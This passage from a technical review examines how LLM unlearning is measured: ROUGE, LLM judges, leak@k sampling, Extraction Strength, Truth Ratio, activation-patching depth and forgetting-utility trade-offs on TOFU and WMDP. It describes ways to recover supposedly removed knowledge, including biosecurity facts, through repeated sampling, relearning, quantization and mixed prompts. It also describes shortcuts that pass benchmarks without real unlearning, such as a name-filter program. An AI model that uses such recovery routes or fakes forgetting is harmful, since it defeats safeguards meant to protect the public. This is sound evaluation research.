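Guessing gives 25%, so the Llama models unlearned with GA and NPO at first appeared to know nothing, but part of the knowledge came back without a hint. The Zephyr models changed much less, although the score for a version of NPO with ordinary training on the retain set rose from 25.5% to 36.6%. Several of the unlearned models had identical first scores to two decimal places, possibly because they chose the same letter nearly every time. If so, the second turn could have stopped them from doing that.

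In another version, the evaluators ruled out a model's first answer if it was wrong and let it answer again. Many models then reached about 70% overall accuracy, but guessing both times would give 50%. Accuracy on only the questions a model first missed is a fairer measure, and guessing gives 33% there. On those questions, Llama scored 67.5% after GA and 36.8% after RMU. RMU's low score is consistent with real removal of the knowledge, but Pan and Wang point out that the RMU models also changed their answers less readily when corrected, so they may just have become less responsive.

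Pan and Wang also asked the questions after several turns of conversation on other topics. Llama models unlearned with GA or NPO recovered some accuracy even when the earlier turns had nothing to do with biology and didn't use multiple choice. Zephyr's recovery depended more on whether the earlier questions were also multiple choice. Practice with the format can't teach a model biosecurity, so at least part of the unlearning had affected its willingness or ability to choose an option rather than its knowledge.

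## Can the scores used to judge unlearning be trusted?

A multiple-choice test can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that has only stopped picking letters. Other automatic scores are also misleading, because some miss cases where the model still reveals what it was supposed to unlearn and others count cases where it doesn't.

### Word overlap

ROUGE can give a high score to an answer that omits the stored fact and a low score to one that reveals it, even on the same question. The stored answer about Carmen Montenegro is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which has ten words. If an unlearned model replies "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance", the fact is gone, but eight of the ten words match in order, so ROUGE-L recall is 0.8. If the model replies "Mostly historical novels", it reveals the fact,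 but only one word matches, so the score is 0.1.

On the forget set, the wrong reply about romance therefore looks like a leak, and the correct reply about historical novels looks like successful forgetting. If Carmen were a retained author, the wrong reply would score high and the correct one would score almost zero. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) scored a nearly identical wrong answer that gave the genre as fantasy. It got 0.8 on ROUGE and 0.83 on a comparison of sentence vectors, which is supposed to capture meaning.

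*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE with an LLM judge on the same unlearned models, which were meant to forget two TOFU authors. For each model's answer, the judge, GPT-4o, picked the factually closest match from the true answer, the retrained reference model's answer and several wrong answers.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Answers closest to the truth, according to the judge |
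|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.93 | 95% |
| Retrained reference model | 0.40 | 22% |
| GradDiff | 0.61 | 67% |
| NPO | 0.43 | 40% |
| UNDIAL | 0.31 | 43% |

Judged by ROUGE, NPO almost matches the reference model, which had never seen the true answers, and UNDIAL has over-unlearned. But GPT-4o judged that both still gave the true answer about twice as often as the reference model. The two authors tested have only 40 questions between them, so the gap is seven or eight answers. GPT-4o's scores also need a baseline, since it judged even the reference model closest to the truth 22% of the time.

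### How reliable are LLM judges?

Rezaei and colleagues checked 200 of GPT-4o's choices by hand and agreed with 96% of them. All 200 choices were about one model unlearned with NPO, and the team was checking its own judge. Picking the closest of several candidates is also easier than grading an answer on a scale, so the 96% figure may not apply to other judges or tasks.

A grading error rate of 4% matters little when a model reveals 40% of the facts, but a great deal when it appears to reveal 1%. For example, after unlearning with Choi and colleagues' method, SAUL, a model answered 1.5% of reworded questions correctly, as graded by GPT-5.1. If GPT-5.1 made mistakes as often as GPT-4o did, its mistakes could outnumber the answers it marked correct.

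Some studies compare one automatic judge with another. Reisizadeh and colleagues found similar patterns of leakage on TOFU whether they used GPT-4o-mini or a small classifier that checks whether one sentence implies another. This suggests the two judges are consistent, but both could make the same mistakes.

The instructions a judge receives may matter more than its error rate. Rezaei and colleagues told their judge, GPT-4o, to answer that gibberish matches none of the candidates, and their forgetting score counts that answer as a success. A model that had collapsed into producing only gibberish would get a perfect forgetting score, so the score is only useful alongside a measure of utility.

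Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, gave their judge almost the opposite instructions. DeepSeek's reasoning model graded answers to forget-set questions from 0 to 10 for relevance, refusal and helpfulness. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, a model unlearned with gradient ascent, which could no longer write a sentence, scored 0 on all three. The original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored only slightly higher, with 0.86 for relevance, 0.04 for refusal and 0.19 for helpfulness.

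Liao and colleagues trained their own model to explain its refusals, and it scored between 6.5 and 7.8. When they trained it on refusals without explanations, its average forgetting score rose from 7.0 to 9.0, while its score for retained abilities fell from 4.2 to 2.9. The grades reward clear refusals, which a developer may well want, but they don't measure how much knowledge is left. A retrained reference model that guessed fluently would score poorly. The judge, DeepSeek, also wrote the refusals used in training, so it may favor replies that resemble its own.

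### Multiple choice

Reordering the options can change a multiple-choice score. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) mention this in *Position* as a weakness of language-model tests in general, but they don't measure it for unlearned models. A damaged model that always picks A, for example, would score 30% on a test where A is correct for 30 of 100 questions, and 20% if the evaluator shuffled the options so that A was correct for only 20. It would score exactly 25% if the evaluator asked every question four times, with the correct option once in each position.

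Even a stable score is weak evidence of what the model would write freely. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example in which a model unlearned with RMU chose the wrong option on a WMDP question, which counts as forgetting when accuracy is the measure, but included correct information in its written answer.

The same paper reports that after unlearning with NPO, the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 26%, close to guessing. When the experimenters added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. They interpret this as over-unlearning, but a model that had lost only the biosecurity knowledge should choose that option too. The model's free-form answers were gibberish, which is better evidence of damage.

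### One answer or many?

Most benchmarks examine only one answer per question. They use *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step. Chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the risk with leak@$k$, the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers:

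$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\leq j\leq k}S_j\Big].$$

$S_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the fact answer $j$ reveals. It can come from ROUGE, a classifier or an LLM judge, so any fault in that score also affects leak@$k$.

To estimate it, they sampled $n=200$ answers to each question. If each answer either reveals the fact or doesn't, and $c$ of them do, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

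The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers in which no answer leaks the fact. If 4 of the 200 answers leak it, a single answer does so 2% of the time, but a group of 50 contains at least one leak about 69% of the time.

On the TOFU benchmark with 20 authors to forget, a model unlearned with NPO leaked 19% of the facts under greedy decoding. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled answers from the same model, questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples on average, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall average rose only from 19.0% to 20.5%. That average alone would not have shown that many apparently forgotten facts could still appear.

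The next table compares greedy answers with the best of 128 samples. The small classifier decided whether an answer revealed the fact.

| Model | Greedy answer reveals the fact | At least one of 128 samples does |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference model | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 74.5% |
| BLUR with NPO | 9.5% | 55.2% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. But the reference model, which never saw these authors, also gets 62.2%, since 128 guesses are often enough to hit on a genre or a parent's profession. NPO is 10.7 points above the reference model under greedy decoding and 12.3 points above it with 128 samples. GradDiff's gaps are 21.2 and 21.3 points, while BLUR ends up below the reference model. Compared with the reference model, then, drawing 128 samples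 revealed little leakage on average that the greedy answers had missed, although gaps tend to shrink as all the scores approach 100%. The paper's own method scores only 4.1% with 128 samples, which looks like over-unlearning.

Individual questions can give stronger evidence. One question was to name an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the few most likely tokens, the NPO model gave the wrong name, "Amos Golan". Without the restriction, at least one of its 128 answers gave the correct name, Moshe Ben-David. The reference model didn't produce that name in 128 tries. A full name is hard to guess, so this is good evidence that NPO had left the fact in the model.

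A news question about which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, is much weaker evidence. The NPO model gave the correct number, 669, within 64 samples, but so did the reference model. A user who sees 64 different answers may also be unable to tell which is right.

### OpenUnlearning's test of the scores

A more systematic way to check a score is to test it on models whose knowledge is already established. Dorna and colleagues tested 12 scores this way before using some of them to rank unlearning methods. Extraction Strength and Truth Ratio, two of the most successful scores, avoid some of ROUGE's problems.

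*Extraction Strength* measures how much of the stored answer the model can complete without help:

$$\text{ES}=1-\frac{k}{|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model produces the rest exactly. Treat each word of Carmen's ten-word answer as a token. If the model recites the whole sentence, ES is 1. If it can add "Historical Fiction" only after the evaluator supplies the first eight words, ES is 0.2. A model that has lost the sentence template but kept the genre therefore still gets some credit for it. But ES requires the exact stored wording, so "Mostly historical novels" would count for nothing.

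*Truth Ratio*, in the version that Dorna and colleagues use here, compares a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of the correct answer with a wrong answer $\hat y$ of similar form:

$$\text{TR}=\frac{p(\tilde y\mid x)}{p(\tilde y\mid x)+p(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

If the paraphrase naming historical fiction has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.15, TR is 0.8. If unlearning then makes both sentences ten times less likely, TR is still 0.8, because the paraphrase remains four times as likely as the wrong answer. A score based only on the probability of the correct answer would make the model appear to have forgotten.

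For the main test, Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned 60 copies of Llama-3.2-1B on facts about the 180 retained TOFU authors. They also trained 30 of these copies on the target facts about the other 20 authors, using the original answers, paraphrased answers or biographies. The remaining 30 received either no additional data, wrong answers to the same questions, or biographies of celebrities. For each of these six conditions, they trained ten models, one for each combination of five learning rates and two training lengths.

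A score's *faithfulness* is the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen model with the facts than for a randomly chosen model without them. A score that is always higher for models with the facts has a faithfulness of 1, and a random score has 0.5.

*Robustness* is whether a rating of successful unlearning still holds after someone changes the model. The experimenters measured it on a separate collection of about 400 unlearned models from eight methods. For each score, they excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that the score still rated as knowing the facts. They then changed the remaining models in two ways.

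The first change was quantization, which rounds the parameters to 4 bits each to save memory. Rounding can't add knowledge, so a score that rises afterwards had probably missed some. The second was relearning, one training pass through the forget set. Both an unlearned model and the reference model will learn from it, but an unlearned model that improves faster has probably kept part of the knowledge. The two measures are

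$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\,1\right),\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{reference}}}{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}},\,1\right),$$

where $m$ is the score and $\Delta$ is its rise during relearning. If the reference model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, then $R=0.5$. Robustness is the harmonic mean of the average $Q$ and $R$.

| Score | Faithfulness | Quantization ($Q$) | Relearning ($R$) | Robustness |
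|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

ROUGE put about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. Ten of the models without the facts had learned wrong answers to the same questions, so they probably made the "Romance" mistake repeatedly. These ten may also make Truth Ratio look better than it is, because they had learned to prefer false answers.

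Truth Ratio separated the two groups best but did worst on relearning. Paraphrased probability, the probability the model assigns to a reworded correct answer, was almost perfect on relearning but put 29% of the pairs in the wrong order. Robustness means little without faithfulness because, as Dorna and colleagues point out, a score that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust. Extraction Strength had the best combined result of all 12 scores.

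MUSE measures privacy with tests for statistical traces of the training data, which had a weakness similar to Truth Ratio's. One of these tests, Min-K, scored 0.93 for faithfulness but 0.52 for robustness.

The test used one small model and facts learned by fine-tuning, so the ranking of scores may differ for knowledge from pretraining. It also measured faithfulness by comparing models that had learned the facts with models that never had. Unlearned models are often in between, and no one knows exactly how much each one retains.

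### A score based on the model's activations

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, look for knowledge inside the model using activation patching. They copy the activations from one model into another while both process the same text, and observe how the output changes. Their *Unlearning Depth Score* uses the original model, the retrained reference model and the unlearned model.

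They first give the original model a question and the stored answer, and record the log-probability of the words that carry the fact. Then they replace the original model's activations at one layer with the reference model's, at the positions where the model predicts those words. Let $\Delta_l$ be the resulting fall in log-probability for layer $l$. A large fall means the original model carries information at that layer that the reference model lacks. Layers with a fall of 0.05 or less don't count.

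They repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations, which gives a second fall, $\Delta'_l$. If unlearning has removed the fact, the unlearned activations should do as much damage as the reference model's. The score for one question is

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l\,\min\big(1,\max(0,\Delta'_l/\Delta_l)\big)}{\sum_l\Delta_l}.$$

A depth of 0 means that the knowledge is intact, and 1 means that as little is left as in the reference model.

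In one example, a DPO model was meant to forget the answer "historical fiction". At layer 13, the reference model's activations lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, but the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299. Across all layers, the depth was 0.21. A simpler technique, which uses the model's last layer to read its inner activations directly, gave an erasure score of 0.80. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had changed the form of the activations enough that this direct reading failed, but the original model's later layers could still use them.

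Lee and colleagues repeated Dorna and colleagues' faithfulness test with 30 models of each kind. For robustness, they used 150 unlearned models and a different formula, which also penalizes a score for falling after quantization. The robustness columns below are therefore not directly comparable.

| Score | Faithfulness, Dorna and colleagues | Faithfulness, Lee and colleagues | Robustness, Dorna and colleagues | Robustness, Lee and colleagues |
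|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Unlearning Depth Score | – | 0.97 | – | 0.93 |

Of the 20 scores, the depth score ranked first in both faithfulness and robustness. Its lead in faithfulness over Truth Ratio is small, but its lead in robustness is large. It also has an advantage in this test, because its formula uses the retrained reference model, and some of the models without the facts had nearly the same training as that model. This advantage can't fully explain the result, since other scores that use the reference model did worse.

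The score also has practical limits. Computing it requires access to the model's activations, so an outsider who can only send questions can't do it. In practice, developers will rarely have a reference model. When Lee and colleagues left out the first step, the ranking of the 150 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.994), but the scores no longer had a fixed meaning between 0 and 1. The formula caps each layer at 1, so over-unlearning looks like perfect unlearning. The tests cover only TOFU, where most answers are short facts.

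An overall average can hide large differences between question types. In one model trained to refuse, the depth was 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

### Do small changes to a benchmark expose more failures?

All of these scores depend on which questions evaluators choose. In a position paper first released as a preprint in 2024, Thaker and colleagues argue that the usual choice makes unlearning look better than it is. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested forgotten and retained knowledge with separate sets of questions. A method can do well on such a test by learning to tell the two sets apart, but a real question may involve both kinds of knowledge.

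One test on TOFU combined questions about a forgotten author and a retained author in the same prompt. The retrained reference model made up an answer about the forgotten author, Nikolai Abilov, and correctly named the retained one, Adwoa Ampomah. A DPO model declined to answer either question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and then corrupts them, left the whole prompt intact and answered both correctly. Asking the questions separately would have missed the failure.

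For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each harmless MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. The original model's accuracy generally went up, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by about 28 points, almost to chance.

They also showed that a program could pass TOFU without any unlearning. It searched each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if it found one, replaced the answer with a refusal. With 20 authors to forget, it blocked 99.7% of the answers it should have blocked and none of the others. ECO's classifier also relied on a shortcut on WMDP. The testing software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the word "college" appeared only in retain-set subjects. Without that line, the classifier did worse than chance.

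These experiments used methods from 2024 or earlier, but in 2026 Ling and colleagues found RMU's hidden damage again by putting WMDP questions before MMLU questions.

The newer scores address part of the criticism. Dorna and colleagues added paraphrased questions to their tests, so a method gains less from fitting TOFU's original wording. The depth score would detect the name filter, because the filter leaves the model's weights unchanged and would get a depth of 0, meaning no erasure. Extraction Strength would also detect it if the evaluator tested the model directly. If the evaluator saw only the filtered answers, Extraction Strength would be 0, which would wrongly suggest complete forgetting.

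Extraction Strength, Truth Ratio on the forget set and the depth score all measure what is left of the forgotten facts, so they can miss damage to the knowledge a model should keep. A model could score perfectly on all three and still refuse a question about Adwoa Ampomah because the same prompt mentions a forgotten person. Dorna et al. and Lee et al. tested their scores against quantization and relearning, which don't reveal this failure. Finding it requires putting forgotten and retained subjects in the same prompt and comparing the model's answers with those of the retrained reference model.

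## Does removing a fact more thoroughly cost more general ability?

One might expect that removing a fact under every wording would reduce a model's general ability. Zhang and colleagues, who studied which words in a question a model relies on, say that unlearning either leaves the knowledge recoverable or ruins the model. The LLMU model that Ko and colleagues tested at three points fits this description, since most of the damage appeared as the last harmful replies disappeared.

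A single unlearning method may well do more damage to a model's general ability the longer it runs. But another method might remove the same fact with less damage, so this wouldn't show that thorough removal has to be very damaging.

### A benchmark of multi-step questions

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a very clear trade-off in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. They tested six methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter novels. They asked for each fact directly and also asked questions that use it as a step. For example, naming the continent where Louis Joseph held citizenship requires two facts, that he was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe. Other questions require applying a general rule to a case, recognizing an alias, finding what two things have in common, ruling out alternatives, or reasoning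 backwards from a consequence that didn't occur.

The forgetting score for each kind of question is

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}.$$

If accuracy falls from 60% to 15%, the score is 75%. If accuracy rises, the score is negative. Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the forgotten answers by sampling five answers instead of taking the most likely one, by repeating the question's key words, and by rounding the model's parameters to 4 bits. Their robustness score is 100% minus the highest recovery rate. They measured utility as the unlearned model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, expressed as a percentage of the original model's score.

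The headline comparison is for Llama on the Wikidata facts. PALU, a 2026 method that evens out the scores of the likeliest tokens where a sensitive answer begins, reached 93.0% forgetting and 87.1% robustness but kept only 49.9% of the reasoning score. RMU kept 99.2% of it, and according to the paper failed to remove the knowledge. But the paper's detailed forgetting scores for Llama look quite different:

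| Kind of question | PALU | RMU | GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 21.0% | 22.0% | 72.0% |
| Chain of two facts | 11.3% | 33.0% | 82.8% |
| Rule applied to a case | −26.0% | 6.8% | 76.7% |
| Alias | 76.0% | 81.6% | 69.1% |
| Common feature | 80.6% | 87.9% | 74.7% |
| Ruling out alternatives | 78.6% | 81.3% | 33.3% |
| Reasoning backwards | 14.6% | 10.6% | 88.6% |

PALU scores below 93.0% on all seven kinds of question and averages about 37%. RMU averages about 46% and forgot more than PALU on six of the seven. On these figures, the method that preserved reasoning also forgot more, whereas a trade-off would have made it forget less.

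A difference between datasets probably doesn't explain the mismatch. The highest recovery rate Qian and colleagues list for PALU on Llama is 12.9%, which corresponds exactly to the headline robustness of 87.1%. The detailed results and the headline figure therefore seem to come from the same model, and the 93.0% is hard to explain.

The case for a trade-off is stronger if thorough removal means resistance to recovery. On Llama, up to 76.3% of the answers that RMU had suppressed came back. Some of PALU's advantage may come from damaged reasoning, because a model that has lost half its reasoning score will fail multi-step questions even if it still has the facts. But PALU also did much better on direct questions, where at most 4.0% of the answers came back, compared with 73.5% for RMU. On Qwen3-14B, PALU did worse than RMU, with up to 61.6% of its forgotten answers coming back, compared with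 at most 35.5% of RMU's.

Qian and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each method and model, then reported one version of each. This is fairer than using the same learning rate for all of them, but with only one version reported, the results don't show how much reasoning ability the models would have lost if RMU had run for longer.

### Unlearning in more languages

An experiment by Skow and colleagues is more informative because it keeps the method fixed and varies how many languages are used for unlearning. They started with nine models, three from each of three families, that had learned facts about TOFU's fictional authors in six languages. They used SimNPO to unlearn some of these authors in English only, in three languages, or in all six. As in their main test, every run stopped at about 95% removal in the languages used for unlearning. An LLM judge then checked the models'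 written answers in all six languages.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that reveal the whole fact | Gibberish | Retain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Retain damage is the fall in the average probability of correct answers about authors the model should remember.

Unlearning in six languages instead of one cut full leakage by three quarters and increased gibberish more than fivefold, but barely changed the damage to retained facts. That damage was greater with six languages than with three, and only this comparison supports Skow and colleagues' statement that unlearning in every language increases it. The comparison favors the three-language runs because the table uses the best set of three languages for each model, chosen subject to a limit on retain damage. A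 typical set would probably do worse.

The gibberish is a real fault, since a reference model retrained without the forget set would give a fluent wrong answer. The experiment is good evidence that wider forgetting can break more of the answers about forgotten authors. But it is weak evidence that the models got worse at anything else, because the figures appear to cover only answers to forget-set questions and the comparison includes no test of reasoning or general knowledge.

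In a smaller experiment, Skow and colleagues kept three languages but gave more weight in the forget loss to those whose gradients resembled the gradients of the languages left out. For Qwen3, with English, Arabic and Chinese, full leakage fell from 34.4% to 25.7%. Correct answers about retained authors rose slightly, from 80.6% to 81.4%, and gibberish stayed below 1%. For Llama, with English, Arabic and Japanese, leakage fell from 31.8% to 26.3%, but gibberish rose from 5.7% to 18.5%. The reweighting removed more in both models but did clear damage in only one, so additional forgetting doesn't seem to cause a fixed amount of damage.

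### Methods that kept their utility on TOFU

The ranking by Dorna and colleagues is the best evidence against a general trade-off. They gave eight methods the same number of tuning trials to remove what a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had learned about 20 of the fictional authors in TOFU. One method, AltPO, works like DPO but trains the model to prefer plausible invented answers, generated by the model itself, over the stored ones.

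| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
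| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

More forgetting does not always mean a greater loss of utility. Across the eight methods, the correlation between forgetting and utility is only about −0.15. AltPO produced more forgetting than RMU and preserved far more utility, while UNDIAL produced less forgetting than either NPO or SimNPO and still reduced utility by about a fifth.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. For SimNPO this is

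$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.32}+\frac{1}{0.63}+\frac{1}{1.00}}=\frac{3}{5.71}\approx 0.53.$$

NPO did better than SimNPO on forgetting and almost as well on utility, but its privacy score was only 0.06:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.52}+\frac{1}{0.06}+\frac{1}{0.99}}=\frac{3}{19.6}\approx 0.15.$$

The privacy score is higher the more closely a model resembles the retrained reference model on four tests for traces of the forget set. A model scores low if it predicts those texts unusually well because it still remembers them, or unusually badly because it has over-unlearned them, which also reveals that someone singled them out. NPO's forgetting score is well above the reference model's, so its low privacy score is probably due to over-unlearning. Dorna and colleagues give the same explanation for GradDiff, which has a forgetting score of 0.97.

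Only the privacy score penalizes over-unlearning. The forgetting score keeps rising as a model drops below the reference model, which defines perfect unlearning. If NPO had SimNPO's privacy score, its overall score would be 0.66, higher than the reference model's 0.58. Without privacy in the average, SimNPO falls from first place to sixth.

SimNPO matched the reference model's forgetting score of 0.31 and lost no measured utility. Methods with higher forgetting scores did lose utility: NPO lost 0.01, AltPO 0.05 and GradDiff 0.21. Because these are different methods, the pattern could be a coincidence, but it suggests that some of the damage attributed to thorough removal comes from pushing forgetting past the reference model's level.

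The ranking is limited evidence, though, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by its combined forgetting and utility. The table therefore shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a developer should expect. The utility score also includes no test of reasoning. SimNPO's forgetting looks less complete in other languages, where Skow and colleagues found that much of the information could still be accessed.

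### When a training step has to do harm

Overlap between the gradients of the forget set and the retain set is one cause of damage. *How Hard Can It Be?* calculates how much overlap makes damage unavoidable. Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the model's ordinary loss on the forget set and $g_r$ the gradient on the retain set. A small change $\Delta w$ in the parameters changes the two losses by about $g_f\cdot\Delta w$ and $g_r\cdot\Delta w$. Suppose each step must raise the forget loss by at least $Q$ and have length at most $R$.

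The greatest possible rise is $R\|g_f\|$, from a step straight along $g_f$. A developer who asks for less can use part of the step to move in a direction that lowers the retain loss. The paper proves that every permitted step will raise the retain loss exactly when

$$g_r\cdot g_f>\sqrt{\|g_r\|^2\|g_f\|^2-\frac{Q^2\|g_r\|^2}{R^2}}.$$

This becomes easier to read after dividing both sides by $\|g_r\|\|g_f\|$. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two gradients, and let $q=Q/(R\|g_f\|)$ be the share of the greatest possible rise that the developer demands. The condition is then

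$$\cos\varphi>\sqrt{1-q^2},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \varphi<\arcsin q.$$

If the developer requires a step to raise the forget loss by at least half of the greatest possible amount, the step must harm performance on the retain set when the forget and retain gradients are less than 30 degrees apart. This threshold rises to 64 degrees if the developer requires nine tenths of the greatest possible amount, and falls to about 6 degrees for one tenth. Unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, a developer who accepts slow progress can find a step that raises the forget loss without harming performance on the retain set.

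So the formula describes a trade-off between utility and speed. An experiment with an image classifier supports this reading. With a larger $Q$, the model reached the same target forget loss in fewer passes through the data but performed worse on the retain set.

But more thorough removal does begin to harm general performance as training continues. In the same classifier, the inner product $g_r\cdot g_f$ increased during unlearning, and performance on the retain set eventually began to fall. The paper suggests that fewer and fewer directions remain that serve both forgetting and retention. A developer may therefore be able to remove the first part of a memory without losing general ability, but lose some when removing the last part.

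The paper also tested Llama-2-7B on a version of TOFU. Two methods, GradDiff and the paper's own HAMU, raised the forget loss and lowered the retain loss in the same run, which would be impossible under a strict trade-off. However, the retain loss covers only data that these methods train on. One version of HAMU is also guaranteed not to worsen the retain loss, but only if the training steps are small. In the experiments, it worsened the loss slightly until the experimenters lowered the learning rate.

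### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

Whether a developer can remove a fact without damaging the model's other knowledge may depend on how the model learned it. According to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, an October 2026 paper, this is possible in principle for facts learned in fine-tuning, but removing facts learned in pretraining must damage other knowledge under certain assumptions.

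Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters after pretraining, and let $\Delta$ be the change made by fine-tuning the model on new facts. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores $\theta_0$, which does not contain those facts and has all the model's original abilities.

With pretrained facts, $\theta_0$ already contains the knowledge to be removed, so unlearning has to move the parameters away from it by some change $\delta$. Let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the model's score on the target facts must fall. The argument assumes that, near $\theta_0$,

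1. the target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the parameters;
2. small changes can improve other knowledge at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$, because pretraining has already brought it close to its best;
3. every change $\delta$ also carries a penalty on other knowledge of at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2$.

The limit on the target score means that the parameters must move by at least $\gamma/K$. Any movement costs at least $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\delta\|^2-\varepsilon_0\|\delta\|$ in other knowledge. If $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/(2K)$, it follows that

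$$\text{loss of other knowledge}\;\geq\;\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}\;>\;0.$$

When $K=2$, $\mu=0.4$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.02$, lowering the target score by 1 reduces other knowledge by at least 0.04, and lowering it by 2 reduces other knowledge by at least 0.18. Doubling the forgetting more than quadruples the minimum loss. If the assumptions hold, more thorough removal does more damage to other knowledge, and the damage rises steeply.

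The result depends mostly on the assumed penalty, which applies to a change in any direction. That comes close to assuming the conclusion. A language model has billions of parameters, and a single direction that lowered the target score without affecting other knowledge would break the assumption. The paper calls this assumption strong and the result conditional. The bound also applies only near $\theta_0$. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set could be just as capable, with very different parameters. At most, the theorem shows that small adjustments to an existing model reduce its general ability.

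Even for fine-tuned facts, going back to $\theta_0$ has a drawback, because it undoes everything that fine-tuning taught. On TOFU, it would remove what the model learned about the 180 authors it should remember as well as the 20 it should forget. An unlearning method still has to separate the two groups, and many fail. But a good solution is close by, because fine-tuning $\theta_0$ on the 180 authors produces the reference model.

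In the paper's experiments with image-and-text models, fine-tuned facts faded faster than pretrained ones. The gap was large under NPO but smaller on average across eight methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others collapsed. The experiments used the same settings for both kinds of knowledge and tracked only the forget set, so they support a difference in speed but don't show how much other knowledge a model loses when each kind is forgotten to the same degree. The claim that this loss differs between the two kinds is still theoretical.

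A separate test covered only pretrained knowledge of real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. It used new images and questions about the same subjects, so a method couldn't succeed just by fitting its training examples. These are multiple-choice results for Qwen3-VL-8B. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set.

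| Model | Forget set, subject shown in an image | Forget set, subject named in text | Retain set, image | Retain set, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| GradDiff | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% | 68.1% |

RMU stopped the model from answering when it had to recognize the subject in a picture, but left the knowledge about that subject almost untouched. GradDiff removed much more of that knowledge and lost 30 points on retained images. SCRUB doesn't fit this apparent trade-off, because it lowered accuracy on the text questions nearly as much as GradDiff did and hardly harmed performance on the retain set. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, SCRUB lowered accuracy on the forget set's text questions only from 79.9% to 75.2%. No method removed the knowledge in both formats and both models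 without a large loss elsewhere.

Poor tuning can also create the appearance of a trade-off. On LLaVA, many of the settings tested lowered accuracy on the retain set as much as on the forget set. The best settings, found by a separate search for each method, did far better. Even the ranking of methods depended on the learning rate. At 0.00001, RMU beat a method that combines gradient ascent with a KL term, but at 0.00005 it lost to that method by a wide margin.

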